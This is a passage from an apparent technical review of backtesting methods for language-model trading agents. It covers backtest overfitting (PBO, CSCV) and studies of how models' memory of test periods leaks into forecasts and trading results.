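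Adding hopeless trials lowers the median. If half of the columns contain strategies that were bound to lose, any sensible strategy will rank in the upper half, and the PBO will be low. Bailey and colleagues advise including only configurations that someone had a reason to try.

When an optimisation program guides the search, it uses the results of earlier attempts to decide what to try next. Its early attempts may be poor strategies that nobody would have traded, so Bailey and colleagues want the matrix to include only the solution each search settles on.

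PBO compares a winner only with the other trials in its own matrix, so a high PBO doesn't mean that every strategy is bad. If all the trials have similar and high Sharpe ratios, the winner's rank is mostly due to chance and the PBO will be high, even though any of them would have been a good choice. Pav imagines two researchers, Alice, who tests many different ideas, and Bob, who tests a few variants of one idea. Bob's variants will probably perform alike, so his PBO could be higher than Alice's even if his strategy is better.

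A low PBO also does not mean that the winner will make money, since it may only lose less than the others. Bailey and colleagues therefore report the probability of loss, the share of splits in which the winner has a negative out-of-sample result. They also compare selecting the winner with picking a trial at random, to see whether selection improved the whole range of outcomes.

CSCV takes the returns in the matrix as given. If the simulator charged too little for trading or used data that wasn't available at the time, CSCV will calculate the PBO from incorrect returns. An error that helps a strategy in every block even lowers the PBO, because the strategy then wins in both halves. CSCV also can't detect that a strategy depends on market conditions that lasted throughout the sample. A strategy that works only while interest rates are falling can have a PBO near zero if rates fell for the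 whole period.

Bailey and colleagues warn against using PBO to guide the search. If a researcher keeps adjusting a set of strategies until the PBO is low, the low value is itself a result of selection. In *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026) also distinguish between a score that directs a search and one that checks its result, but their company's trading platform separates the two less clearly. Its search can maximise performance on held-out data, and the PBO calculation then uses the results from those same data. This differs from minimising the PBO, but the held-out data have already influenced which strategies survive.

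### Later alternatives

Witzany's alternative is a Bayesian simulation that first estimates which true average returns, volatilities and correlations are plausible given the observed returns. It then draws one plausible set, simulates a past and a future from it, picks the strategy that did best in the simulated past and records how it does in the simulated future. After 1,000 repetitions, the PBO is the share of these picks that fall below the median in the simulated future. Because the past and the future are drawn separately, high returns in one don't force a strategy to have low returns in the other.

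The version in the table lets each strategy's true average be exactly zero, so it can also estimate how often the winner has no skill. For the 200 rules as observed, that estimate was 55%. The best rule had earned about 21% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 1.2, but its average return over the following 1,000 days was −5.2%. That fits the sceptical estimate, but one outcome can't show which method gives the better PBO. The method also relies on assumptions that CSCV avoids, chiefly that returns are normally distributed and that their distribution doesn't change over time. A simpler version without the zero-skill option gave a PBO of only 0.17 for the same rules, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of model.

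Koshiyama and Firoozye use a covariance penalty, which doesn't require splitting the data. It lowers a strategy's performance score according to how many parameters the researcher fitted and how much data were available. However, they derive it for strategies that are linear formulas, and it's unclear what parameter count to use for a language model with a prompt.

Combinatorial purged cross-validation also splits the data in many ways, but it refits the strategy in each split. Santoni and colleagues describe a search program on their platform that finds the best settings using only the training part, then applies them unchanged to the test part. The procedure removes observations near the boundary between the two parts (the purge) and leaves a gap after the test part (the embargo), so that information doesn't leak from one to the other. CSCV, by contrast, only rearranges returns that the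 strategies have already produced. For an AI agent, the purged version would mean retuning the prompt in every split, but the underlying model would keep whatever it had learned about the test part.

Santoni and colleagues also combined PBO, the DSR and three other tests into a single score. In simulated markets, a strategy with real skill scored higher than one without it 98.9% of the time. The DSR alone achieved 98.8%, so PBO and the other three tests together added almost nothing to telling skill from luck in that setting. On real market data that they had not used before, the combined score showed no significant relationship with later performance, but the strategies in that set had little skill to detect.

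### What the matrix would hold for AI agents

For AI agents, each column would hold the daily returns of one configuration, such as a particular model, prompt and memory setting. All configurations would have to trade on the same dates under the same rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) already estimates PBO for another kind of trading agent, one that learns by trial and error, using one column for each combination of training settings.

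Published studies of agents built on language models don't seem to calculate PBO. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found none that calculated PBO or the DSR. Readers can't calculate PBO themselves, because the studies report average results and CSCV needs the full series of returns for every configuration.

When each configuration is run several times, the number of columns in the matrix should depend on how the researcher chooses the result to report. Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations, each run five times. If the researcher compares the average of each configuration's five runs, there are 12 candidates. If the researcher reports the best single run, there are 60. The extra runs measure the randomness of the model's replies, but they add no rows to the matrix because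 they all use the same market history.

Prompts that change during the research are harder to include. Suppose a researcher revises a prompt 20 times after looking at the results. Under the rule for guided searches, only the final prompt would get a column, and with a single search there would be nothing to compare it with. Gencay instead gives every logged trial its own column, which shows the whole search but includes early versions that nobody would have used. Neither choice solves a problem that Xu and colleagues point out, which is that a prompt revised in response to June's results can't be treated as if it had existed in March, because its March returns already benefit from what the researcher learned later.

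An agent's memory can also link the blocks. If the agent writes a note in January and still trades on it in September, one lucky inference can raise its returns in many blocks. The configuration may then perform well in both halves of a split, which would lower the PBO even if the agent has no lasting skill. A model that memorized the test period during training could have the same advantage in every block.

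Comparing models also shortens the usable period, because every model must have the same rows. In a post-cutoff test, the matrix can start only after the latest of the models' training cutoffs. For example, a matrix with both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna would have to begin in March 2026.

Most published tests of these agents are short for this purpose. In a six-month test, each half of a split covers about three months. The standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio over three months is about 2, so a difference between prompts would have to be very large to be detected. A PBO near 0.5 from such a test may therefore mean only that the test was too short to tell a better configuration from a worse one.

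## How much do language models remember of the periods they are tested on?

Language models learn from text, and much of the text about any period was written afterwards. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a sentence stating that Nvidia's shares surged 190% in 2023 on an AI boom. If a model trained on such sentences is backtested on 2023, its training data already included the outcome, even though it did not include the test itself.

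Memory of later events can also change how a model interprets older text. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) imagine asking a model about the tone of a 2007 article on housing. A model that had read nothing later might call it optimistic, while one that has read about the 2008 crisis might call it negative. Checking the simulator's inputs would reveal nothing wrong, because the article is genuine point-in-time data and the later information is in the model. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model read companies' earnings calls from 2019 and named COVID-19 as a risk.

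Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. Knowing wouldn't change the answer to a task such as extracting names or reported figures from a document, but it could change the answer when the task is judging sentiment, picking out risks or forecasting. Those three tasks make up most of a trading agent's work.

### Asking a model what it remembers

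The simplest probe asks for a past figure and gives the model nothing to work it out from. Lopez-Lira and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has a training cutoff of October 2023. These were its average errors:

| Figure requested | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
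| S&P 500, daily close | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| Month-end share price, largest fifth of companies | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Month-end share price, smallest fifth of companies | 15.2% | 97.8% |

The figures before the cutoff start in 1990, except for share prices, which start in 2014. Unemployment usually changes little from month to month, so even a guess can come close. On the stock index, which is a harder test, GPT-4o's answers implied the right direction for the day's move 81% of the time before the cutoff but only 46% after it.

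An agent in a backtest also sees recent prices. When the model was given the previous two closes, its error for dates after the cutoff fell to 0.64%, close to the 0.50% for dates before it, because yesterday's close is a good estimate of today's. Memory still showed in the model's predictions of whether the price would rise or fall, which were correct 81% of the time before the cutoff and 54% after.

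Recall was best for large companies and recent years. From 2014 to the cutoff, GPT-4o got the direction of the monthly move right 80% of the time for the largest companies but 49% for the smallest, no better than a coin toss. Memory therefore helps most with the large companies that published agents usually trade.

Recall can't explain some of the study's high scores. Given a company's previous two month-end prices, GPT-4o got the direction right about 74% of the time both before and after the cutoff.

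Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found weaker recall in another model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. It gave fairly accurate figures for unemployment and inflation back to the Second World War but missed many short-term swings in GDP growth. Crane and colleagues suspect the difference from the GPT-4o results comes from the model or the prompt. Their measure of growth, a single quarter's change at an annual rate, is also volatile and therefore harder to remember.

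Claude also mixed first published GDP estimates with later revisions, regardless of which the researchers asked for. An agent can therefore draw on revised figures even if the simulator supplies only data available on the simulated date.

A stock-picking agent mainly needs to predict which stocks will do better than others. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. The model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80), where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction.

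For windows after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25 (−0.05 to 0.55), which is consistent with no ability. The two intervals overlap slightly, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But a correlation of 0.69 without any data is hard to explain except by memory.

Models' own reports are a poor guide to what they remember. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions, with three or four possible answers for each. Its measure of knowledge excludes figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing on the remaining questions would score about 27%. GPT-5 answered 76% of them correctly, but said it knew only 38% of the facts in the full set. It answered correctly on 61% of the facts it said it didn't know.

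A model's memory can also end well before its stated training cutoff. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama-3.3-70B, but the model's accuracy in this test fell to chance after mid-2021. The stated cutoff describes the training data, and a model may retain little from the latest part of that data.

### Telling a model to forget, and hiding names

Some researchers instruct the model to ignore everything after the simulated date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010, then asked whether GDP growth in each quarter exceeded 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later quarters.

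That result depends on where the instruction appears. The researchers had put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. When they put it in the user's message instead, the model refused to answer for 32 of the 50 later quarters and was right about only two-thirds of the rest. The refusals don't show that it had forgotten the answers, since a model can refuse a question it could answer.

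In a test closer to a backtest, the researchers told GPT-4o to use no knowledge from after the previous day and asked it for that day's S&P 500 close. The instruction lowered its accuracy in predicting whether the index would rise or fall from 81% to 70%, still far above the 42% it achieved for dates after its actual training cutoff.

Qian and colleagues found an even clearer gap between a model's stated and actual knowledge. When they told GPT-5 to answer as if it were a past date, the share of facts it reported as already known fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. A researcher who checked only those reports would conclude that the instruction had worked.

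Hiding names and dates also often fails, because a model can identify the company from the remaining text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of earnings calls, and GPT-4o still identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time. More broadly, it identified 66% of large companies, 41% of medium-sized ones and 31% of small ones.

Masked companies are harder to identify from short texts. Given a single masked headline about a company in the largest tenth, GPT-4o identified the company 7.5% of the time. That is above the 1.4% expected from random guessing, but only slightly above the 7.0% expected from always naming the company with the most headlines.

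Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model may remember a period even if it fails a memory probe, because a different question might bring the memory out. GPT-4o's average error for Apple's share price since 1990 was 36% with no context but 6% when it was given the previous two months' prices. Those prices would help even a model with no memory, but GPT-4o also got the direction of the price right more often, 84% of the time compared with 73%.

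### Trading results before and after the cutoff

The probes show that models remember market history, but they don't measure how much this adds to an agent's profits. Li and colleagues ran five published agents (FinMem, FinAgent, FinCon, TradingAgents and QuantAgent) on GPT-4o. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in two six-month periods, one well before the model's cutoff (April to September 2021) and one after it (July to December 2024). The researchers chose periods with similar market gains, 13.8% and 13.4%.

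All five agents did much worse in the second period. Their Sharpe ratios fell by between 51% (QuantAgent) and 62% (FinCon), and their returns by between 50% (TradingAgents) and 72% (FinMem).

Memory would produce this pattern, but the five matching results are weaker evidence than they appear. The comparison uses only one pair of periods, and markets with similar index returns can differ in other ways. Each six-month Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4, so the difference between the two has a standard error of about 2. A single agent's ratio could easily fall from 2 to 1 by chance. The agents also used the same model, stocks and trading days, so the five falls are far from independent.

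Li and colleagues added three tests to check for memory more directly. In the first, they altered the information agents received about ten large companies, at 30 dates per company between January 2022 and June 2023. They removed or changed important events, replaced prices with averages or random series, and altered technical indicators and company fundamentals. Depending on the agent, between 69% (TradingAgents) and 82% (FinMem) of predictions stayed the same, although they should often have changed if the agent relied on this information.

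Predictions that rarely change could come from memory, but they could also come from an agent that recommends "buy" nearly every time. All of the dates were before the training cutoff, so the test can't show whether the predictions would change just as rarely for a period missing from the training data.

In the second test, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 answered 2,000 questions about the same 18 months. The average scores ranged from 85% on share prices to 93% on the effects of events. The scores include partial credit, such as half a point for a price within 3% of the correct one. Some questions also contained strong hints. A model that knows nothing about March 2023 could still guess that the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank hurt technology shares at first.

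In the third test, Li and colleagues deliberately trained two small open models further on data that covered the test period. The data described 30 large American companies from 2020 to 2022, and the test covered the first half of 2022. One model's accuracy rose from 52% to 72%, and the other's from 55% to 77%. On data the models had not seen, accuracy fell by about a fifth.

This is the paper's most direct evidence because it compares each model with itself. It shows that training on a period can raise a model's score for that period while making the model worse elsewhere. The effect may differ in size for a general model, whose training data contains the same facts among a vast amount of other text.

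*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) repeated the before-and-after comparison with a different agent, three other models and some simple trading rules as controls. The agent traded five technology stocks and adjusted its portfolio once a month. The table shows each strategy's return minus the return from holding the five stocks, in percentage points.

| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
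|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Agent with Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| Agent with DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Buy recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random positions | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The agents' results fell the most. But memory may not explain their whole decline, because random positions, which involve no memory, also did 10 points worse in the second period. The study used the same two periods as Li and colleagues, so it can't show whether the pattern holds at other times.

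The result for DeepSeek is especially uncertain. Benhenda gives its training cutoff as July 2024, while Qian and colleagues say none has been published. If the model was trained on later text, the second period was not new to it.

Benhenda also tested three commercial models designed to contain no information from after January 2020, so both periods fell after their cutoff. Their results relative to holding the stocks changed by about one point or less between the periods. This supports memory as the explanation, although the smallest model earned almost exactly what the stocks did in both periods.

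### How a date changes a forecast

Economic forecasts allow a cleaner experiment because a researcher can keep the data fixed and change only the date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave three open models the current interest rate, economic growth and inflation in the United States and asked for forecasts a year ahead. Each model received the same figures in two prompts, one with the real date, such as 15 May 2005, and one with the date February 2030. Both prompts included an instruction to use only the supplied figures and knowledge from more than three years before the real date. If the models had followed this instruction, the two sets of forecasts should have matched.

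The researchers collected 100 forecasts per prompt at 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025. For all three models and all three variables, the forecasts differed between prompts by more than chance would explain. The gaps were largest around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given figures from November 2008, the models usually identified the start of a recession when the prompt included the real date, but emphasized the risk of inflation more when it included the false one.

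Some of this difference comes from context that people had at the time, since a forecaster in November 2008 also knew that there was a financial crisis. That context can still make a backtest misleading, because the model will lack similar background for events after its training. Eliseev and Seleznev also found that Qwen3, in a forecast dated August 2008, cited the sharp fall in oil prices of late 2008 and early 2009, which had not yet happened.

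Models may also react to a date for reasons unrelated to memory. To check, the researchers varied the date between 2025 and 2035, a period the models had no memory of. Forecasts changed somewhat, and Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season, but the changes were mostly smaller than those between forecasts with real and false dates.

In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) asked 15 models to propose investment ideas from monthly economic data and counted how many bet on a fall. Adding the date to the data made all six models from 2026 more pessimistic about crisis months relative to calm years. The same happened with four of five models from 2025, but with none of the three from 2024 that Jia could measure. Studies of older models may therefore understate how strongly a date affects newer ones.

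When Jia attached a false date to the data, the pessimism depended on the false date. A model can therefore act on a general impression of a period, for example that late 2008 was a terrible time to own shares, without recalling how a particular price moved next.

### When memory lowers the score

A model's general impression of a company can be wrong for a particular decision. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares. They simulated buying after good news and betting on a fall after bad news, holding each position for about a day and ignoring trading costs. They then replaced company and product names with "Blahblahblah" and repeated the test.

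Hiding company names from GPT-3.5 increased profits on headlines from January 2015 to September 2021, which fall within the model's training period. The effect was strongest for large companies. If the model had mainly remembered how shares reacted to each headline, profits should have fallen. Glasserman and Lin call the result a distraction effect. Their example is a headline about Google announcing its quarterly results tomorrow, with no other information. A model that remembers a good year for Google may classify this as good news, although the headline contains none.

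For headlines from October 2021 to December 2022, after the cutoff, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Glasserman and Lin conclude that most of the distraction came from knowledge of the future. But the later period was much shorter, which makes any difference harder to detect. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the balance between useful and distracting memories may differ in newer models.

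False memories may do more harm than missing ones. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four recent models about 1,300 settled questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and then had them forecast new ones. For each new question, they looked at how well a model remembered the ten most similar settled ones.

Forecasts were worst where a model had confidently recalled the wrong outcomes. Bhaskara and colleagues measured forecast error from 0 to 1, where answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25. Ten wrong memories went with an error about 0.20 higher than ten partly correct ones, and ten missing memories with an error about 0.07 higher. The researchers didn't change what the models remembered, so thin coverage of a topic in the training text could have caused both the false memories and the poor forecasts.

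## Can the effect of memory on a test score be measured?

Researchers usually check whether memory affected a test score by comparing results from before and after the training cutoff, as *Profit Mirage* does. They take a better result before the cutoff as a sign of leakage.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried this check on five leading models, using questions whose answers the models should not have been able to memorize. The questions came from ForecastBench, a public collection of yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites. For each model, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff, and compared the older half with the newer half.

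Their score is the human crowd's squared error on a question minus the model's, so a positive score means the model beat the crowd. Squared error is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Four of the five models scored significantly higher on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. For comparison, raising a forecast from 50% to 56% for an event that then happens improves the score by 0.056.

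Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to how recent a model's knowledge is. A model knows the background to questions about the month after its cutoff, but its knowledge is steadily more out of date for questions about later months. Recent knowledge is a legitimate advantage, like that of an analyst who has read last week's newspapers.

When they tested all five models on the same questions, which resolved from March 2026 onwards, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017 and none was significant. The gap therefore depended on the length of the test period, and a change in the mix of questions over time may also have contributed, but neither of these is an effect of memory.

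This second comparison does not rule out one other explanation. If a model had been trained on text from after its stated cutoff, it could have remembered some of the older questions, which starting in March 2026 would have excluded. But Jia's measurements, described below, suggest that a model's memory usually ends before its stated cutoff.

### Why more data would not help

The problem can be written as a subtraction. Let m be the squared error that researchers observe, m₀ the error the model would have made using only legitimate knowledge, and L the reduction in error due to leakage:

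m = m₀ − L

We can observe m₀ directly only after the cutoff, where L is zero; before it, we see only m. Suppose a model's average error is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after. Without memory, its error before the cutoff may still have been 0.15, so that recency explains the whole difference, or it may have been 0.20, so that memory does. Both cases produce the same forecasts and outcomes, so testing more questions would only measure the 0.15 more precisely, not show which case is true.

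Zhang and Stadie prove that, without further assumptions, skill, recency and leakage can't be separated using only forecasts and outcomes. In this example, L could be anywhere from 0 to 0.85. The upper end is unrealistic, since always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25. But even if we assume the honest error is at most 0.25, L could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.10.

Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out an effect of memory, because the earlier questions may have been harder and memory may have offset the added difficulty.

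### How much a partial memory adds

A model may remember only a hint of what happened. Zhang and Stadie represent this as a forecast that moves part of the way from the honest forecast to the truth:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is the share of the distance covered. Suppose the honest forecast for an event that did happen was 0.4:

| Share of the way to the truth (w) | Forecast | Squared error | Share of the maximum gain |
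|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

If memory moves a forecast halfway to the truth, its squared error falls by three-quarters, because halving an error cuts its square to a quarter. In general, if memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way, the squared error falls by w × (2 − w) times its value without memory.

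The gain from memory also depends on how wrong the forecast would have been without it. If that forecast had been 0.9 instead of 0.4, perfect memory could have reduced the squared error by only 0.01. Memory therefore inflates scores most on surprising outcomes that the training text covered well, and an average leakage rate across all questions doesn't show this.

The formula assumes that memory always moves a forecast towards the truth. Bhaskara and colleagues found that confident false memories were associated with worse forecasts, so the assumption won't always hold. The two estimators below don't need it, but they measure a net effect, in which helpful and harmful memories can cancel out.

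### Two ways to estimate the effect

One way to estimate the effect of memory is to compare a model's error just before and after its training cutoff. Memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, whereas the benefit of recent training data should fade gradually as questions get further from it. The size of any abrupt rise in error at the cutoff therefore estimates this effect, provided that the stated cutoff date is right and that performance without memory doesn't jump at the same point.

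The jump measures memory only for questions that resolved just before the cutoff. The training text may contain little about the latest outcomes, and some outcomes, such as the result of an election with a clear leader in the polls, are nearly certain before they are official. Both make the jump smaller, so a model with no visible jump may still remember older outcomes well.

The other estimator compares the model with an older one whose cutoff precedes every question in the test. The older model's results can change over time because of recency or a different mix of questions, but not because of memory. Subtracting its change from the newer model's gives an estimate of the memory effect. For example, Qwen3.5 scored 0.060 better on questions that resolved before July 2025 than on later ones. GPT-5, whose cutoff came before all the outcomes, scored about 0.040 better on the earlier questions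 than on the later ones. The estimated memory effect is the difference, 0.020, with a 95% interval from −0.063 to 0.074.

This method assumes that without memory, both models' results would have changed by the same amount. When Zhang and Stadie used GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose knowledge ends in 2021, as the older model, the estimate for Qwen3.5 rose to 0.055. A model that is too weak or out of date gains little from recency, so subtracting its change leaves some of Qwen3.5's recency gain in the estimate. Even GPT-5 was an imperfect match, because on questions new to both models, Qwen3.5's advantage over it shrank by about 0.015 a month. If the same trend held earlier, it would have inflated the 0.020 estimate made with GPT-5.

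If the method's assumptions hold, a researcher can correct a score by adding the estimated effect back to the model's error. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), by the same two researchers, instead filters leaked claims out of a model's reasoning.

### Tests with planted answers

Zhang and Stadie checked the estimators against a known amount of leakage by training two copies of an open Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens (pieces of words) of general text. They mixed in news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions that had resolved before April 2026. The documents covered the same topics for both copies but gave the outcomes to only one, so that copy could memorize answers while both gained similar background knowledge.

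The number of documents per question varied at random from 0 to 64. Having the answers made no difference on questions with no documents. It lowered the squared error by about 0.01 with one document per question, 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted that the gain would be concentrated on the harder questions, but overestimated it on the hardest ones, where the model made less use of what it had read.

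The jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052 for the copy with the answers and 0.012 for the copy without them. But the answers improved forecasts by only 0.024 on average, less than half the jump. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which shifted the model's forecasts towards "no" on every question. This did little harm before the cutoff, where few of the events happened, but more after it, where about 36% did. Part of the jump therefore came from worse forecasts after the cutoff, so Zhang and Stadie advise against treating a jump as the gain per question.

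The experiment shows that the jump can detect memory, but it hardly tests whether the method can tell memory from recency. The copy without answers scored almost the same before and after the cutoff (a difference of 0.001), so the simple comparison would have worked here too. In computer simulations with a strong recency effect and no memory, the estimated jump was about zero, as it should be. But the simulations assumed that the recency effect fades smoothly, which the method requires.

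### What the estimators found in leading models

Zhang and Stadie then applied the estimators to commercial and open models. The last column gives the smallest effect that each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Comparison | Models | Estimated effect of memory | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at each model's cutoff, relative to two newer models | DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | −0.051 to 0.034, none significant | 0.053 to 0.111 |
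| Change across July 2025, relative to GPT-5 | Qwen3.5, Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M3 | −0.034 to 0.020, none significantly positive | 0.046 to 0.098 |
| Jump at the cutoff, relative to archived live forecasts | GPT-5.5 | 0.078 (0.057 to 0.124) | not reported |
| Jump at the cutoff, relative to archived live forecasts | GPT-5.4 | 0.037 (−0.015 to 0.158) | not reported |

The null results don't show that these models are free of leakage. In the planted experiment, the average gain from memory was 0.024, and none of the comparisons in the first two rows could have reliably detected a gain that small. The newer models in the first row have cutoffs in January 2026, so they may remember the same outcomes as the models under test. In that case, subtracting their results would hide some of the effect. In the second row, Qwen3.5's cutoff is some time in 2026, so it may have seen outcomes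 from both before and after July 2025. The comparison would miss memory that helped equally in both periods.

The one positive result, for GPT-5.5, uses a better reference: forecasts that models made before the outcomes existed. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts from GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 that ForecastBench had archived. The jump of 0.078 is larger than any the same kind of comparison gave at dates when no cutoff occurred, where the largest was 0.048. But only 60 of the questions resolved before the cutoff.

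The jump method also gave mixed results on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming-contest problems. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about nine percentage points more problems from just before their cutoffs than the comparison models' results would suggest. But the estimate for GPT-5 was −11.9 points, because the comparison models improved more than GPT-5 did on later problems. If two models' performance can differ that much without help from memory, a positive estimate from a poorly matched pair could be just as misleading.

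### Where a model's memory ends

The jump method depends on knowing the cutoff. In the HindsightBench audit, Jia looked for the end of each model's recall by asking, usually 20 times per month tested, which way the market had moved that month. Jia set the end at the last month for which more than a tenth of the model's answers gave a direction rather than "I don't know."

Twelve of the 15 models recalled enough to measure, and their memories ended between December 2023 and October 2025. Of the seven with an official cutoff, five had memories that ended three to eight months before that cutoff, one had a memory that ended in the same month, and one had a memory that ended a month later.

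GPT-5.5's recall ended in June 2025, six months before its stated cutoff, which is hard to reconcile with the jump that Zhang and Stadie found at December 2025. The two results don't contradict each other outright, because a model may recall elections or court rulings up to a later date than monthly market moves. But the mismatch weakens the evidence of leakage in GPT-5.5.

The audit is cheap, at $19 to $30 for two mid-priced commercial models and at least $115 for GPT-5.5. But it measures how a date changes a model's forecasts, not how much memory adds to a score. The result can also depend on how a provider runs the model. Showing Qwen3.6-27B the date increased how often it bet on a fall by 19 percentage points more in crisis months than in calm years. The difference was only 6 points when Jia ran the same model at a higher numerical precision.

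### Are forecasts better where recall is likelier?

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tests for memory within the training period by checking whether a model's forecasts work better for companies and dates it is more likely to have memorized.

They first gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had closed up or down. The model could also answer "unknown". They measured recall as the probability the model assigned to "up" plus the probability it assigned to "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999. This measure counts a confident "up" or "down" as recall even when the answer is wrong.

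Separately, the model rated 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. Gao and colleagues then fitted this equation, with adjustments for each company and date:

next-day return = a × rating + b × recall + c × (rating × recall) + noise

If c is positive, the ratings predict returns better where recall is more likely. The estimate of a was 0.14% and that of c was 0.16%, with a t-ratio of 3.64. The next-day return for a good headline was therefore 0.14 percentage points higher than for a neutral one where the model recalled nothing, and 0.30 points higher where it was certain that it recalled the outcome.

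They repeated the test with 106,994 earnings calls, from which the model predicted companies' capital spending two quarters later. The value of c was again positive but only just significant, with a t-ratio of 2.01.

Memory is only one possible explanation. Dramatic news moves prices more and is also easier to remember. A rating of +1 could therefore go with larger returns on memorable days even if the model used only the headline.

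Gao and colleagues answer that c was no longer significant after the cutoff. But in 2024 the recall measure was below 0.0001 for every headline, which left almost no variation for testing whether ratings worked better where recall was higher.

The recall question itself provides better evidence. When the model was given no headline, the direction it recalled predicted the next day's return where recall was above the median, but not where it was below. This shows that the model had stored real outcomes, but not how much it relied on them when rating headlines.

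The headline ratings were also more useful after the cutoff than before it. A one-step better rating was associated with a 0.44% higher return in 2024, compared with 0.21% in the training period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have shown no sign of memory.

The test can indicate that memory contributes to forecasts, but it doesn't estimate how much. The result may also vary by model. Jia ran a related test, which isn't a direct replication because it measures whether the link between recall and accuracy differs between forecasts of rises and falls. The coefficient was significantly positive for Kimi-K2.6 and significantly negative for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

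### From single questions to a chain of trades

Zhang and Stadie's two estimators also work for other scores with fixed limits, such as the share of answers that are correct. The rule that half the memory brings three-quarters of the gain does not apply to these scores, because it comes from squaring the error. If a model recalls the answer half the time and otherwise answers without using memory, it gets half of the possible gain in accuracy.

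Trading adds a threshold, such as buying only when a rise seems more likely than a fall. An agent with this rule stays out whether it puts the chance of a rise at 40% or 45%, so a faint memory may change nothing. If memory moves the forecast from 45% to 55%, the agent buys and gets the full return on the trade.

The jump method would be hard to apply to a trading agent. An agent that trades weekly makes only about 13 rounds of decisions in the 90 days on each side of a cutoff, all in the same market. Over periods this short, the difference between the two sides' annualised Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 2.8. The agent also carries its portfolio across the cutoff, so shares it bought because of something it remembered can keep gaining afterwards, which makes the jump less distinct.

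Comparing two versions of an agent on the same days removes some of this noise. Wang compared 43 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the model saw real company names and dates. When it did, the average return was 1.3 percentage points higher, but the agents also took more market risk. Their beta was higher in 38 of the 43 pairs, by 0.21 on average. The extra return is therefore not clear evidence that the agents picked stocks from memory.

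GPT-5.6 Luna recalled many of the 2022 share-price moves when Wang asked about them directly, but it forecast no better with real names than without them. A model can evidently remember a period without using that memory to trade. However, the trading runs could have missed a sizeable effect, because the alpha of a single run had a standard error of about 7.2% a year.

Individual decisions offer more data. Wang scored 9,101 purchases and sales by how each stock did relative to the market over the next five days, so each decision resembles a forecasting question. A researcher could ask the model what it recalls about each stock and date, then apply Gao and colleagues' test to the decisions. But Gao and colleagues had about ten times as many headlines. With a tenth of the data, an effect as strong as theirs would have a t-ratio of only about 1.2, and less if decisions made on the same day tend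 to succeed or fail together.

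## Can later information be kept out of a historical simulation?

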